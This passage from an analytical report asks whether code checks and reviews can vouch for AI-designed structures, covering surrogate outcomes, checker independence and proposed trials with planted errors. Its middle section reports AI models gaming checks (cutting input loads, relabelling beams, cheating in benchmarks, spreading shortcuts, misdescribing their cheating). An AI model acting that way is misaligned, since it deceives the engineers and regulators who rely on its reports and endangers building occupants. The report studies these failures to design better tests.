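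Bibaut and colleagues also show why a surrogate can mislead even if the treatment acts only through it. People with more free time watch more and keep their subscriptions, so the correlation between the two overstates how much extra viewing helps retention. Similarly, careful engineering firms pass more design checks on the first try and probably also supervise construction better. If a careless firm buys an AI tool, its pass rate may rise to that of a careful firm while its supervision stays the same.

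### The case for a physical surrogate

Structures obey known physics, which is a good argument for early measurement. A column that has lost a quarter of its capacity is equally likely to fail whoever designed it, so a structure's true capacity comes close to satisfying Prentice's condition. Few surrogates in medicine are as well justified. However, a code check calculates capacity from a model of the structure, and the model can have the wrong supports.

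William LeMessurier understood the Citicorp tower well enough to reopen its design. If AI design leaves nobody who understands a building that well, it raises the risk in a way that no measurement of capacity would show. Hung and Chen call such an effect fundamentally unidentified when nobody observes the treatment (here, AI design) and the late outcome in the same cases. Their method allows for some hidden causes but still has to assume that there is no such effect.

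Taking more measurements helps with a different problem, which is noise. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, work out how much. In their simplest case, k equally noisy measurements of one underlying quality recover this share of the true effect:

kσ_S² / (kσ_S² + σ_E²)

where σ_S² is the real variation between cases and σ_E² is the variation due to noise. If the two are equal, one measurement recovers half of the effect and nine recover 90 per cent. For a building, the nine might include an equilibrium check, a hand calculation and a comparison with similar designs. But the formula assumes that each measurement's errors are independent of the others', and that the treatment acts only through the quality they measure. Nine checks on the beams would reveal nothing about the gusset plates.

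### What technology companies have learned

Online companies face the same problem and run enough experiments to study it. A large platform runs at least 10,000 a year, typically lasting between three days and three months, but its managers care about results over quarters or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The workshop's standard problem was to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect daily users after six months, using seven days of clicks, likes and return visits.

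The experts were fairly positive about early results. An effect that was good in the short run was usually good in the long run too, though its size often changed. When Netflix reviewed 200 experiments, the decision it would have made at two weeks matched the one at two months in 95 per cent of them. The simplest surrogate was the early value of the same measurement, such as using this week's daily users to predict daily users in six months, and it was hard to improve on. More complex indices were harder to explain, and managers trusted them less.

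The exceptions were mostly changes that traded quality for quick gains. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube pushed "trashy" videos down its rankings, watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

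Surrogates also stopped working when people optimized for them. One participant described a company that finds users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. It could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without doing much for day-60 activity. Most participants thought an index worked only for the kind of experiment it came from, so one built on notification tests could badly mislead anyone changing a ranking algorithm. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute" for a well-run long-term experiment.

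Much of this is the judgment of people who work at the companies, and they acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Still, they have far better data than anyone in structural engineering.

### Why buildings are harder

The main difference is that a platform sees huge numbers of users stay or leave, while a building regulator sees almost no collapses. The length of the wait matters less. Six months is about 26 times as long as seven days, so if only that ratio mattered, two years of data should be enough to predict 50.

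The platforms' best surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome, therefore doesn't work here. For collapses within 50 years, it would be collapses within two years, and that count will be zero for nearly any tool, good or bad. The workshop's list of cases where simple surrogates do poorly includes rare one-off events and radically new products, and an AI-designed building is both.

Combining many quick measurements into an elaborate index would not solve this, because learning the index purely from experiments takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has measurements. No AI-designed building has a 50-year result. Older buildings do, but their records are poor, and floods and collisions caused many of the recorded failures. Estimates from non-experimental records can also be badly wrong. In a 21-month test of advertising on the radio service Pandora, several standard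 methods for estimating long-run effects without an experiment often gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign.

Each new AI model may also count as a new kind of treatment. Even if engineers established that passing a check meant the same thing for GPT-5.2 as for a human designer, they would have to establish it again for GPT-6.2. The learning delays calculated for staged use are a separate obstacle and would remain even if every measurement were perfect.

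### Judging the reasoning or the result

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years about a similar choice. A trainer can use process supervision, which means reading a model's plan and reasoning and rewarding steps that look sound, or outcome supervision, which means carrying out the plan and rewarding it if it works.

Results are very useful for training AI models. Running code, for example, is a much better test than reading it, so a company that judges its model's work only by reading it may end up with a weaker model than its competitors. But rewarding good results also rewards any trick that makes results look good. If the trainer discovers a trick months later and penalises it, the model may stop using tricks, or it may stop using only those that are discovered within a few months. People who worry less about this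 reply that companies can divide work into small jobs with clear measures and have other AI models check each one.

True outcome supervision is impossible for structures because no one can wait 50 years to train a model. In practice, outcome supervision would mean rewarding designs that pass a building-code check, which would teach the model to avoid only the errors the check detects. The case for process supervision is therefore stronger here than in programming. An engineer who reads "both ends fixed" in the model's reasoning can compare it with the drawings and object before there is any result.

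Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging whatever produced it. To decide whether a physics textbook is reliable, you can check its claims, or you can look at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Carlsmith argues that the second kind of evidence matters more as the work gets harder to judge. For an AI design tool, that evidence would mostly be how well it does on problems with known answers.

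### Whether skill carries over from fast tasks to slow ones

Relying on quick measurements assumes that a model that does well where feedback is quick will also do well where it is slow. Optimists point out that language models learned a good deal about how events unfold over years from being trained only to predict the next word. And if a model predicts well one, ten and a hundred minutes ahead, it would be odd for it to fail completely at a thousand.

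Sceptics answer that a longer task is different from one that is harder to measure. A model could learn to plan decades ahead and still optimise for whatever its trainers were able to score. In design, it might become very good at producing buildings that pass every inspection for 50 years without necessarily being safe.

Carlsmith suggests a way to test this. If people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Success there is some evidence about level 3, provided the model is not deliberately manipulating the test. A structural version could sort errors by how soon they show:

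1. The file does not run, or the supports do not balance the load. The model gets feedback in seconds, and trains on these.
2. The supports or loads differ from those in the drawings. An expert can find this in a few days. The model gets no training on these, only a test.
3. The published rule does not fit the structure, as with closely spaced columns on a transfer slab. Engineers may take decades to notice.

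If a model improved at level 1 but not at level 2, there would be little reason to trust it at level 3. Improvement at level 2 would be weaker evidence for trusting the model at level 3 than a lack of improvement would be against it, because the answers at level 2 are still in the drawings, while level 3 may have no answers anywhere.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are more pessimistic. They consider research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. They argue that practice tasks are only as good as the evaluation used to grade them, and that skill transfer can't be measured on tasks that nobody can grade. Training on human approval also removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

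They are writing about AI safety research and mainly offer arguments, not measurements. Much of structural design is easier to check than that research, since an expert with enough time can recalculate a beam. Their argument applies best to matters of judgment, such as which loads to consider or whether a formula suits an unusual layout. The transfer slab problem was a matter of judgment.

### Models that game the check

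So far the hidden errors have been honest mistakes. Models also sometimes satisfy a check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that has to bring an overloaded beam within the limits could pass the check by making the beam deeper. It could also pass by reducing the load in the input file, declaring the ends fixed, or leaving the beam off the list of parts to check.

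No study described here has measured how often models do this in structural work, but other tasks provide plenty of evidence. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. In one, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
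|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

For surrogates, the range of rates across these models matters more than any single rate. Even if two of the models pass a check equally often, their passes do not predict the same long-term results. Prentice's condition, which requires a surrogate result to predict the same outcome regardless of who or what produced the design, can therefore fail between one AI model and another as well as between AI and people.

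Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured the gap between passing a test and solving it honestly on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The 22 models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average but solved only 26.1 per cent of the tasks without cheating. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the honest rate. The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more. The models that still cheated searched the web less and probed the test's own software more.

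Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that five leading models tried to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs. The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when researchers asked the models whether they had cheated, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

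Shortcuts can also spread between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, with nothing yet to copy. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. When agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again. A design office whose agents reuse each other's calculation files could spread a bad support assumption in the same way.

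These tests used computing tasks, some of which offered shortcuts that a design office would not. A firm can also remove the easiest shortcuts by fixing the loads and supports before the model starts and letting it change only the member sizes. That would not help if the model had specified the loads and supports itself.

### Tests that could start now

Several tests could improve on a pass rate without waiting for a collapse. The simplest is to plant known mistakes in a set of designs, such as a gusset plate at half its proper thickness, and count how many a review finds. The result can also be used to estimate how many unplanted errors the review missed. If a review finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 9 unplanted ones, it is probably catching about three-quarters of all errors. The designs would then have had about 12 unplanted errors, of which about 3 remain.

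The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the review catches real errors only half as often as planted ones, there were 24 real errors, and 15 remain. People plant the mistakes they can think of, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI models to make some mistakes that no person would.

Testers can plant loopholes as well as errors. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into computing tasks so that software can automatically tell when a model takes one. A structural version might use a design-code checker that skips any member labelled "temporary". If the model relabelled overloaded beams, the log would record the change, and reviewers could identify the exploit without guessing at the model's motives.

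A more realistic test is to give a model the original drawings of a structure that later failed, such as the I-35W bridge or the Surfside pool deck, and ask whether the design is safe. However, the model has probably read the investigators' reports. Changing the dimensions and location may disguise a famous bridge, but a model could still recognise an unusual truss. For research tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by using projects completed after the model's training data end. A model trained before October 2026 cannot have read about the evacuation of Royal Gateway, so the Royal Gateway drawings would make a good test once investigators establish what went wrong.

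The set also needs sound designs, because otherwise a model that flagged every design would get a perfect score. Experts would have to confirm that these designs are sound by recalculating them. Even a model with a good score can be of limited use in practice. If a model flags 90 per cent of flawed designs and 10 per cent of sound ones, then among 1,000 buildings of which 10 are flawed, it would flag 9 correctly and 99 wrongly.

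Consistency tests don't require knowing the right answer, which makes them attractive when feedback is slow. The tester gives the model the same building twice, the second time with the plan mirrored or the units changed from kilonewtons to pounds, and the member sizes should be the same apart from rounding. In an ordinary linear analysis, doubling every load should double every force. Qin and colleagues found that repeated attempts at a task often gave mixed results, which suggests that such tests would catch many errors.

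Comparing a model's repeated attempts at the same task catches only errors that vary between attempts. If a model picks the wrong supports at random one time in ten, five attempts will disagree in about 41 per cent of cases. But if it always wrongly treats a certain bolted connection as fixed, all five attempts will contain the same error and the comparison will miss it.

Accelerated ageing tests a physical specimen instead of a computer model. A bridge detail that carries 2,000 heavy trucks a day for 50 years takes 36.5 million loads. A laboratory machine applying five loads a second could reproduce them in about 12 weeks. The Surfside investigators sped up rust in a similar way. Engineers could build one set of connections designed by AI models and another designed by people for the same brief, then age both sets and load them until they break.

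Such a test measures capacity directly, so it is the best surrogate of the four. It is also the most expensive, and it works for connections but not whole buildings. Rust that forms in weeks may not damage steel the way slow rust does, and the test includes only loads that someone anticipated.

### A result that would settle it

The most informative experiment would randomly assign real briefs to AI models and human designers, then put every design through the same code check. Experts who did not know which designs were the AI's would then use the drawings to recalculate every design that passed. If hidden errors were equally common in both groups, a pass would mean the same thing for both, and regulators could reasonably use pass rates to compare them. If hidden errors were much more common in the AI designs, even a high pass rate would be useless for this comparison.

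For an 80 per cent chance of telling hidden-error rates of 2 and 0.5 per cent apart, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.005 × 0.995] / (0.02 − 0.005)² ≈ 860 designs

That programme has more than ten times as many designs in total as the earlier sample of 150, but detecting the same difference from collapses would take about 74,000 buildings of each kind, watched for 50 years.

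The surrogate would also have to work on past designs. Using only what was available at the time, the same experts and methods should rate designs that later failed as less safe than comparable ones that recalculation has shown to be sound. The result should also hold for several successive AI models.

Even this experiment depends on what the experts can find. If they caught half the hidden errors in both groups, the experiment would still work with about 1,700 designs in each group. But if they caught every human error and only a quarter of the AI errors, they would find errors in 0.5 per cent of designs in both groups and wrongly conclude that the two were equally safe.

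## Whether checkers find errors or miss the same ones

Review, recalculation and inspection all depend on how many errors a checker finds. When two people or tools check the same design, it also matters whether the second finds errors the first missed. Researchers have spent fifty years studying how many errors checkers find, mostly with human engineers, but they know much less about whether two checkers miss the same ones.

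### Tests of human checkers

In 1976, Matousek and Schneider of ETH Zurich published a study of 800 structural failures from insurers' files. They concluded that effective checking could have prevented many of them. But hindsight probably makes checking look more effective than it is, because an investigator who knows which part failed also knows which calculation to redo, while a checker before construction has hundreds to choose from.

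A fairer test is to plant errors in a design and count how many of them people find. *Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) drew on surveys of practising engineers. In one survey, engineers checked wind-load calculations, containing several planted errors, for a low frame. The results did not fit the simple formulas previously proposed for how checkers work, so Stewart and Melchers developed new ones that allowed for the size of the error, the checker's experience and the time spent. For engineers checking their own work, they had only data from students' exam answers. They described the results as preliminary.

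They also simulated the design of a steel rafter, including errors and checks. Checking improved safety most when each check caught between 60 and 90 per cent of the errors, and two checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures caused by design errors. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reports that in an earlier model by Nowak that included the cost of checking, the best number of checks was also one or two. But Nowak's model treated repeated checks as independent, and real checks may not be.

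*Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) describes a Delft simulation of the steps in designing a concrete beam. Each step had a chance of error, which for a calculation ranged from about 1 in 39,000 when it was routine to about 1 in 50 when it needed real thought. If a random draw produced an error, the program changed the result by a random amount and carried it into the next step. A simulated checker sent back any result that looked unrealistic, but after two rounds the design went ahead anyway.

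| Checking | Designs without errors |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Designer checks own work | 85% |
| Designer and a superior check | 89% |

For every 100 designs, the designer let through 15 flawed ones. The superior, who checked for implausible results, removed only 4 of these, but they included almost all the designs with very little steel in the top of the beam. The check therefore reduced the chance of structural failure to about a quarter of its previous level for one type of beam and a fifth for another.

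These figures depend heavily on the inputs, which de Haan and colleagues call "quite subjective". They took their error rates from a method developed for operational tasks and halved them to suit design work. They say the results are useful only for comparing one design process with another.

Measured error rates suggest that checkers have many errors to find. Ren and colleagues cite a survey by Stewart of 25 small design tasks, such as a single calculation, in which engineers' average error rate was 1.63 per cent. If errors were independent, a design with 100 such tasks would have an 81 per cent chance of containing at least one, though most errors would be harmless. A model in which the error rate varies fitted Stewart's data best, so errors probably cluster in some people's work.

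### Design review in practice

Checkers in offices have less time and more distractions than those in a simulation. Crocker and Eatherton (2023) interviewed 22 people at 16 American firms for *State of Internal Design Review Process in Structural Engineering*. Reviewing a building's design typically took about 5 per cent of the project's hours, but the three bridge engineers gave figures of 15, 15 and 40 per cent.

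Eleven of the firms had a formal review process, and they completed it in full on an average of 83 per cent of projects. That figure is probably too high, because the people who agreed to talk were likely to think well of their firm's process, and because the researchers recorded 50 per cent for a firm that said it rarely applied the process in full. Another firm sometimes reviewed a design after sending it to the client, if time had run out. Nobody measured how many errors these reviews caught.

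The interviews also covered where reviewers look most carefully. In 8 of the 20 interviews, engineers mentioned the system that resists sideways forces such as wind. Two mentioned whether the connections would work, and one mentioned brittle failures. The question was open, so an engineer who didn't mention connections may still check them. But if most reviewers concentrate on the same parts of a building, a second review will add little protection for the rest. The undersized plates on the I-35W bridge were connections, and the Surfside deck failed in a brittle way.

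Reviewers also look less closely at work that another firm has signed. When an outside firm designs part of a structure, engineers in 12 of the 20 interviews said they checked that the design matched their overall intent. Only five mentioned checking a few of the designs in detail, and four mentioned checking the assumptions. A lighter check makes some sense when a licensed engineer at the other firm is liable for the work, but it would make much less sense for a design from an AI model, which can't be liable.

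### Different engineers, same mistake

*Konceptuell design av bärande system* (Fröderberg, 2015) reports a Swedish experiment that tested how much engineers differ when they get the same job. The 17 engineers recruited had an average of 12 years' experience. They had a week for each of two tasks and were paid for up to eight hours on each.

In one task, 16 engineers calculated the loads on the columns of a five-storey concrete building. For the same column, the highest answer was about three times the lowest. There was no single right answer, because the load could take several paths, but about half the engineers used a method that Fröderberg considered unsuitable. It ignored how columns and foundations give slightly under load, which changes how much each one carries. Fröderberg calculated that sizing a column from such varied loads would raise its probability of failure by a factor of about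 10,000. In practice the variation might have done less harm, since 11 of the 16 proposed the same column size despite their different loads.

If one of these engineers had used the unsuitable method and another had checked the result, the checker would have used it too about half the time. Neither would have copied the other or worked for the same firm, but they could still share a mistake that is common in their profession.

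The other task was a roof truss spanning 68 metres over a sports arena. The 14 designs ranged from 20 to 50 tonnes of steel. The engineers largely agreed on the loads at the supports, so the lighter trusses were not necessarily unsafe. Some of the heavier ones had inefficient diagonals or used little of the steel's strength.

Despite this range, most of the trusses were 5.7 metres deep, the depth suggested in the architect's drawing. A common rule of thumb would have made them about 6.8 metres deep and saved steel. Fröderberg attributes the shared depth to the software. All the engineers used the same type of program, which needs a complete geometry before it can calculate anything, and many took that geometry from the drawing without questioning it. When they sketched a timber alternative, their ideas varied much more.

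In interviews afterwards, many of the engineers said they felt alone with their responsibility. Somebody nearly always reviewed their drawings, but often nobody reviewed their calculations. Fröderberg concluded that without outside review, a consistent error can become accepted practice in an office or a whole industry.

### What independence is worth

Suppose a set of designs contains 100 errors, and each of two checkers finds 80 of them. If the second checker is just as likely to find the errors the first missed as the rest, it finds 16 of those 20, and 4 are left. But if it misses 60 per cent of them, 12 are left.

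Both versions of the second checker find 80 errors in total, so testing each checker separately would not tell them apart. The difference is in how far their misses overlap. If each checker misses a share m of the errors, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the checkers are independent and 1 when they always miss the same errors. With m = 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12 errors in 100.

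| Second check | Errors it would find alone | Errors left after both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally good | 80 | 4 |
| Independent but weaker | 60 | 8 |
| Equally good, with a correlation of 0.5 | 80 | 12 |
| An exact copy of the first | 80 | 20 |

A weaker checker who uses a different method can be more useful than a better one who repeats the method already used. Someone who recalculates a slab by hand may find fewer errors overall than someone who reruns the software, but may catch more of the errors that rerunning the software would miss.

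Adding more checks may not help either. Twelve errors could remain after two checks if about 11 of the 100 are invisible to every checker, perhaps because the published rule is wrong, and each check finds 90 per cent of the rest. A third check would then reduce the 12 errors to 11.2, and further checks would never bring the number below 11. If the checks were fully independent, fewer than one error would remain after the third.

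When checkers miss the same errors, estimates of how many errors remain can also be too low. A common method of estimating this is to compare two checkers' lists. If each lists 80 errors and 64 appear on both, the estimated total is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. The lists contain 96 different errors, so about 4 remain. If the checkers' misses are correlated as above, 72 errors appear on both lists, and the same formula gives a total of about 89. The lists then contain 88 different errors, so the firm would conclude that about one remained when there were actually 12.

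### Whether AI models share mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues expect the work of AI agents to be more correlated than the work of different people, because agents often share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training process and data. They are also concerned about how people combine evidence, since a reader may treat 20 agreeing analyses as 20 pieces of evidence when they all rest on one assumption. Even if each analysis is right about its own uncertainty, the overall conclusion could be far too confident.

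This is again an argument without an experiment. The problem clearly applies when several copies of one model check a building, but it is less clear how far it applies to models from different companies.

The frame tests described earlier provide a little evidence on whether different models make the same errors. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro come from competing companies. Their SAP2000 files often failed for different reasons, but their ETABS files contained the same mistake, probably because both models had learned a more common format better.

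An engineer who compares two models' wrong answers will see that something is wrong if the answers differ, but matching answers look like confirmation. None of those ETABS files ran, so the shared mistake was harmless, but two models could also agree on a wrong support in a file that runs.

Benchmark averages don't show how often two models make the same error. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, AI models using the specialised workflow missed at least one requirement in about 17 per cent of attempts. If two models failed independently at that rate, both would fail on about 3 per cent of tasks. Researchers could compare that figure with how often both fail in practice, and count how often they build the same wrong structure. Some overlap would occur only because certain tasks are hard for everyone, so human engineers should attempt the same tasks for comparison.

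A model might also be lenient towards work by models like itself. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise authorship from subtle clues, which could make this possible. The AI Security Institute's tests of cheating also give some reason to doubt models' assessment of their own work. But neither finding shows how a model judges another model's beam calculation. Researchers could put the same error into calculations by several models and see whether each model misses it more often in its own work.

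AI models may also share errors with people. An LLM learns structural engineering largely from what engineers have written. If most of those texts treat gusset plates as stronger than the members they connect, a model may well do the same. Adding an AI checker to a human one would then give no protection against errors caused by that belief.

### One model in many firms

Engineers who work separately make mostly unrelated errors. If a country's engineers design 5,000 buildings a year and make a serious error in 1 per cent of them, about 50 buildings a year will have serious faults of various kinds. A check that finds 80 per cent of the errors reduces that number to about 10.

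Suppose that every firm uses the same AI model and replaces it each year, and that 1 version in 100 has a fault affecting every building it designs. The long-run average is still 50 flawed buildings a year, but all 5,000 flawed buildings in an average century come from a single year. If the checkers also use the faulty version, and it can't detect its own fault, they may catch none of the flawed buildings. This is an extreme case, since a real fault would affect only some designs, such as beams with a certain type of connection.

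Even if three models split the market 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a designer and a checker at separate firms would use the same one 46 per cent of the time. A rule requiring a separate organisation to check large bridges would therefore not guarantee an independent check unless it also required a different model or method.

One advantage of a shared error is that many people get a chance to notice it. If 100 firms use the model and each has only a 5 per cent chance of spotting the fault, the chance that at least one will is 99.4 per cent. But the firms have to check in different ways, and whoever finds the fault has to tell the others. If all 100 rely on the same checking software, their combined chance may be little more than 5 per cent. Even many firms checking separately can be slow to find a fault, as transfer slabs showed.

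### Reviewers who rely on the AI

An engineer who would find an error alone may miss it after reading an AI report that lists no errors. The effect is the same as when two checkers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the AI finds 80 of 100 errors. An engineer working separately might find 16 of the other 20, leaving 4. If the same engineer reads the AI's report first, checks less carefully, and finds only 8, 12 errors remain.

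Most of Fröderberg's engineers kept the depth in the architect's drawing although nobody had told them to. A reviewer who starts from an AI model's layout may similarly improve the beam sizes without asking whether the beams are in the right place. The closest evidence from engineering on over-reliance concerns ordinary software. In Crocker and Eatherton's interviews, 4 of the 20 interviewees said software problems were a common subject of review comments, and one of these specifically mentioned relying on software too much. These findings make over-reliance on AI plausible, but they don't show how common it is.

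Checkers could miss more errors if they have less time for review. A building that takes 2,000 hours to design would get about 100 hours of review if the firm spends the usual 5 per cent of design time on it. If AI cut the design work to 500 hours and the firm kept the same percentage, the reviewer would have 25 hours for the same building. The reviewer would probably also understand the design less well because they would have seen less of it develop.

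A firm can limit over-reliance by having the engineer write down their own findings before opening the AI's report. This takes longer than checking the AI's list, because the engineer has to review the whole design. A quicker option is to have the engineer sketch the load path and estimate a few of the largest forces first. That takes perhaps an hour and gives them something to compare with the AI's answer.

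### What AI checkers can add

The best argument for AI checkers is that people leave much of a design unchecked. An AI model can examine every drawing without getting tired or running out of time before a deadline.

Suppose an engineer has time to check one connection in five and finds 90 per cent of the errors in those, which is 18 per cent of all the connection errors. An AI model that checks every connection and finds 60 per cent of the errors would find more than three times as many. If the engineer and the model missed errors independently, together they would find about 67 per cent.

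An AI that checked every joint in the I-35W bridge design could have caught the errors. With only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each of the eight bad joints that investigators first found, it would have had a 0.4 per cent chance of missing them all, if those chances were independent. But if it had assumed, as state officials did, that gusset plates are always strong enough, it would have missed all eight. Asking it to calculate the strength of every plate would therefore be much safer than asking whether the design looked sound.

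Checking everything also produces more false alarms. If a building has 2,000 connections and the AI wrongly flags 2 per cent, an engineer has 40 to look at. At 15 minutes each, that takes ten hours, a tenth of a 100-hour review. That would be a reasonable amount of time to spend to find a weak connection, but a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would use up the whole review.

AI checkers are therefore a good addition for tedious comparisons, such as checking whether the bars in a schedule match those on the drawing. The case for replacing a human checker with an AI is weaker, because an engineer and an AI may share fewer errors than two AI models do. This is a reasonable guess, but it still needs to be measured.

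### A trial with planted errors

Researchers could test whether checkers miss the same errors by planting known errors in real design packages and having people and AI models check them. Each package would contain the brief, drawings, calculations and analysis files for one structure. The packages should be unpublished, so that no model has seen them, and experts should first redo the calculations to remove as many existing errors as possible.

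A useful test would have 60 packages with five planted errors in each, plus some clean packages to measure false alarms. The errors should range from simple slips, such as a missing load, through mismatches with the drawings, to the use of published rules that don't suit the structure. Confidential reports to CROSS would be a good source of realistic examples.

Two engineers from different firms, two copies of one AI model, and a model from another company would check each package separately, without seeing one another's findings. The researchers could then combine any two lists and count the errors both checkers missed, to compare all the pairs without running a new trial for each. A third engineer would check each package after reading one AI report, to measure over-reliance on the AI.

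The most important result would be the share of the first checker's missed errors that the second checker also missed. If the first missed 20 per cent of the 300 errors, the second could be tested on those 60. If the second missed 60 per cent of them, give or take roughly 12 percentage points, that would be about 36 errors. An equally good checker whose misses were unrelated to the first's would miss about 12. These results would be easy to tell apart, although errors within one package are related, which would widen the margin somewhat.

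At 100 hours per review, the three engineers would need 18,000 hours in total, about ten years of full-time work for one person. That is a large expense for a university but a small one for an industry that may soon rely on AI checks for thousands of buildings.

Engineers who know they are in a trial will probably search harder than usual, especially if every package seems to contain errors. A follow-up could plant single errors in a firm's ordinary work over a year, with the firm's agreement. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before construction.

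Results should be reported separately for each type of error, because an AI model might be excellent at finding missing loads and useless at noticing an unsuitable rule. An engineer working with an AI model should be compared with a pair of engineers, since Fröderberg's experiment suggests that people's checks are not fully independent either. If the engineer and the AI together missed fewer errors of a given type than two engineers did, firms could reasonably let the AI do the second check for that type. If two copies of the same AI model missed almost as many errors as one copy, regulators should count them as a single check.
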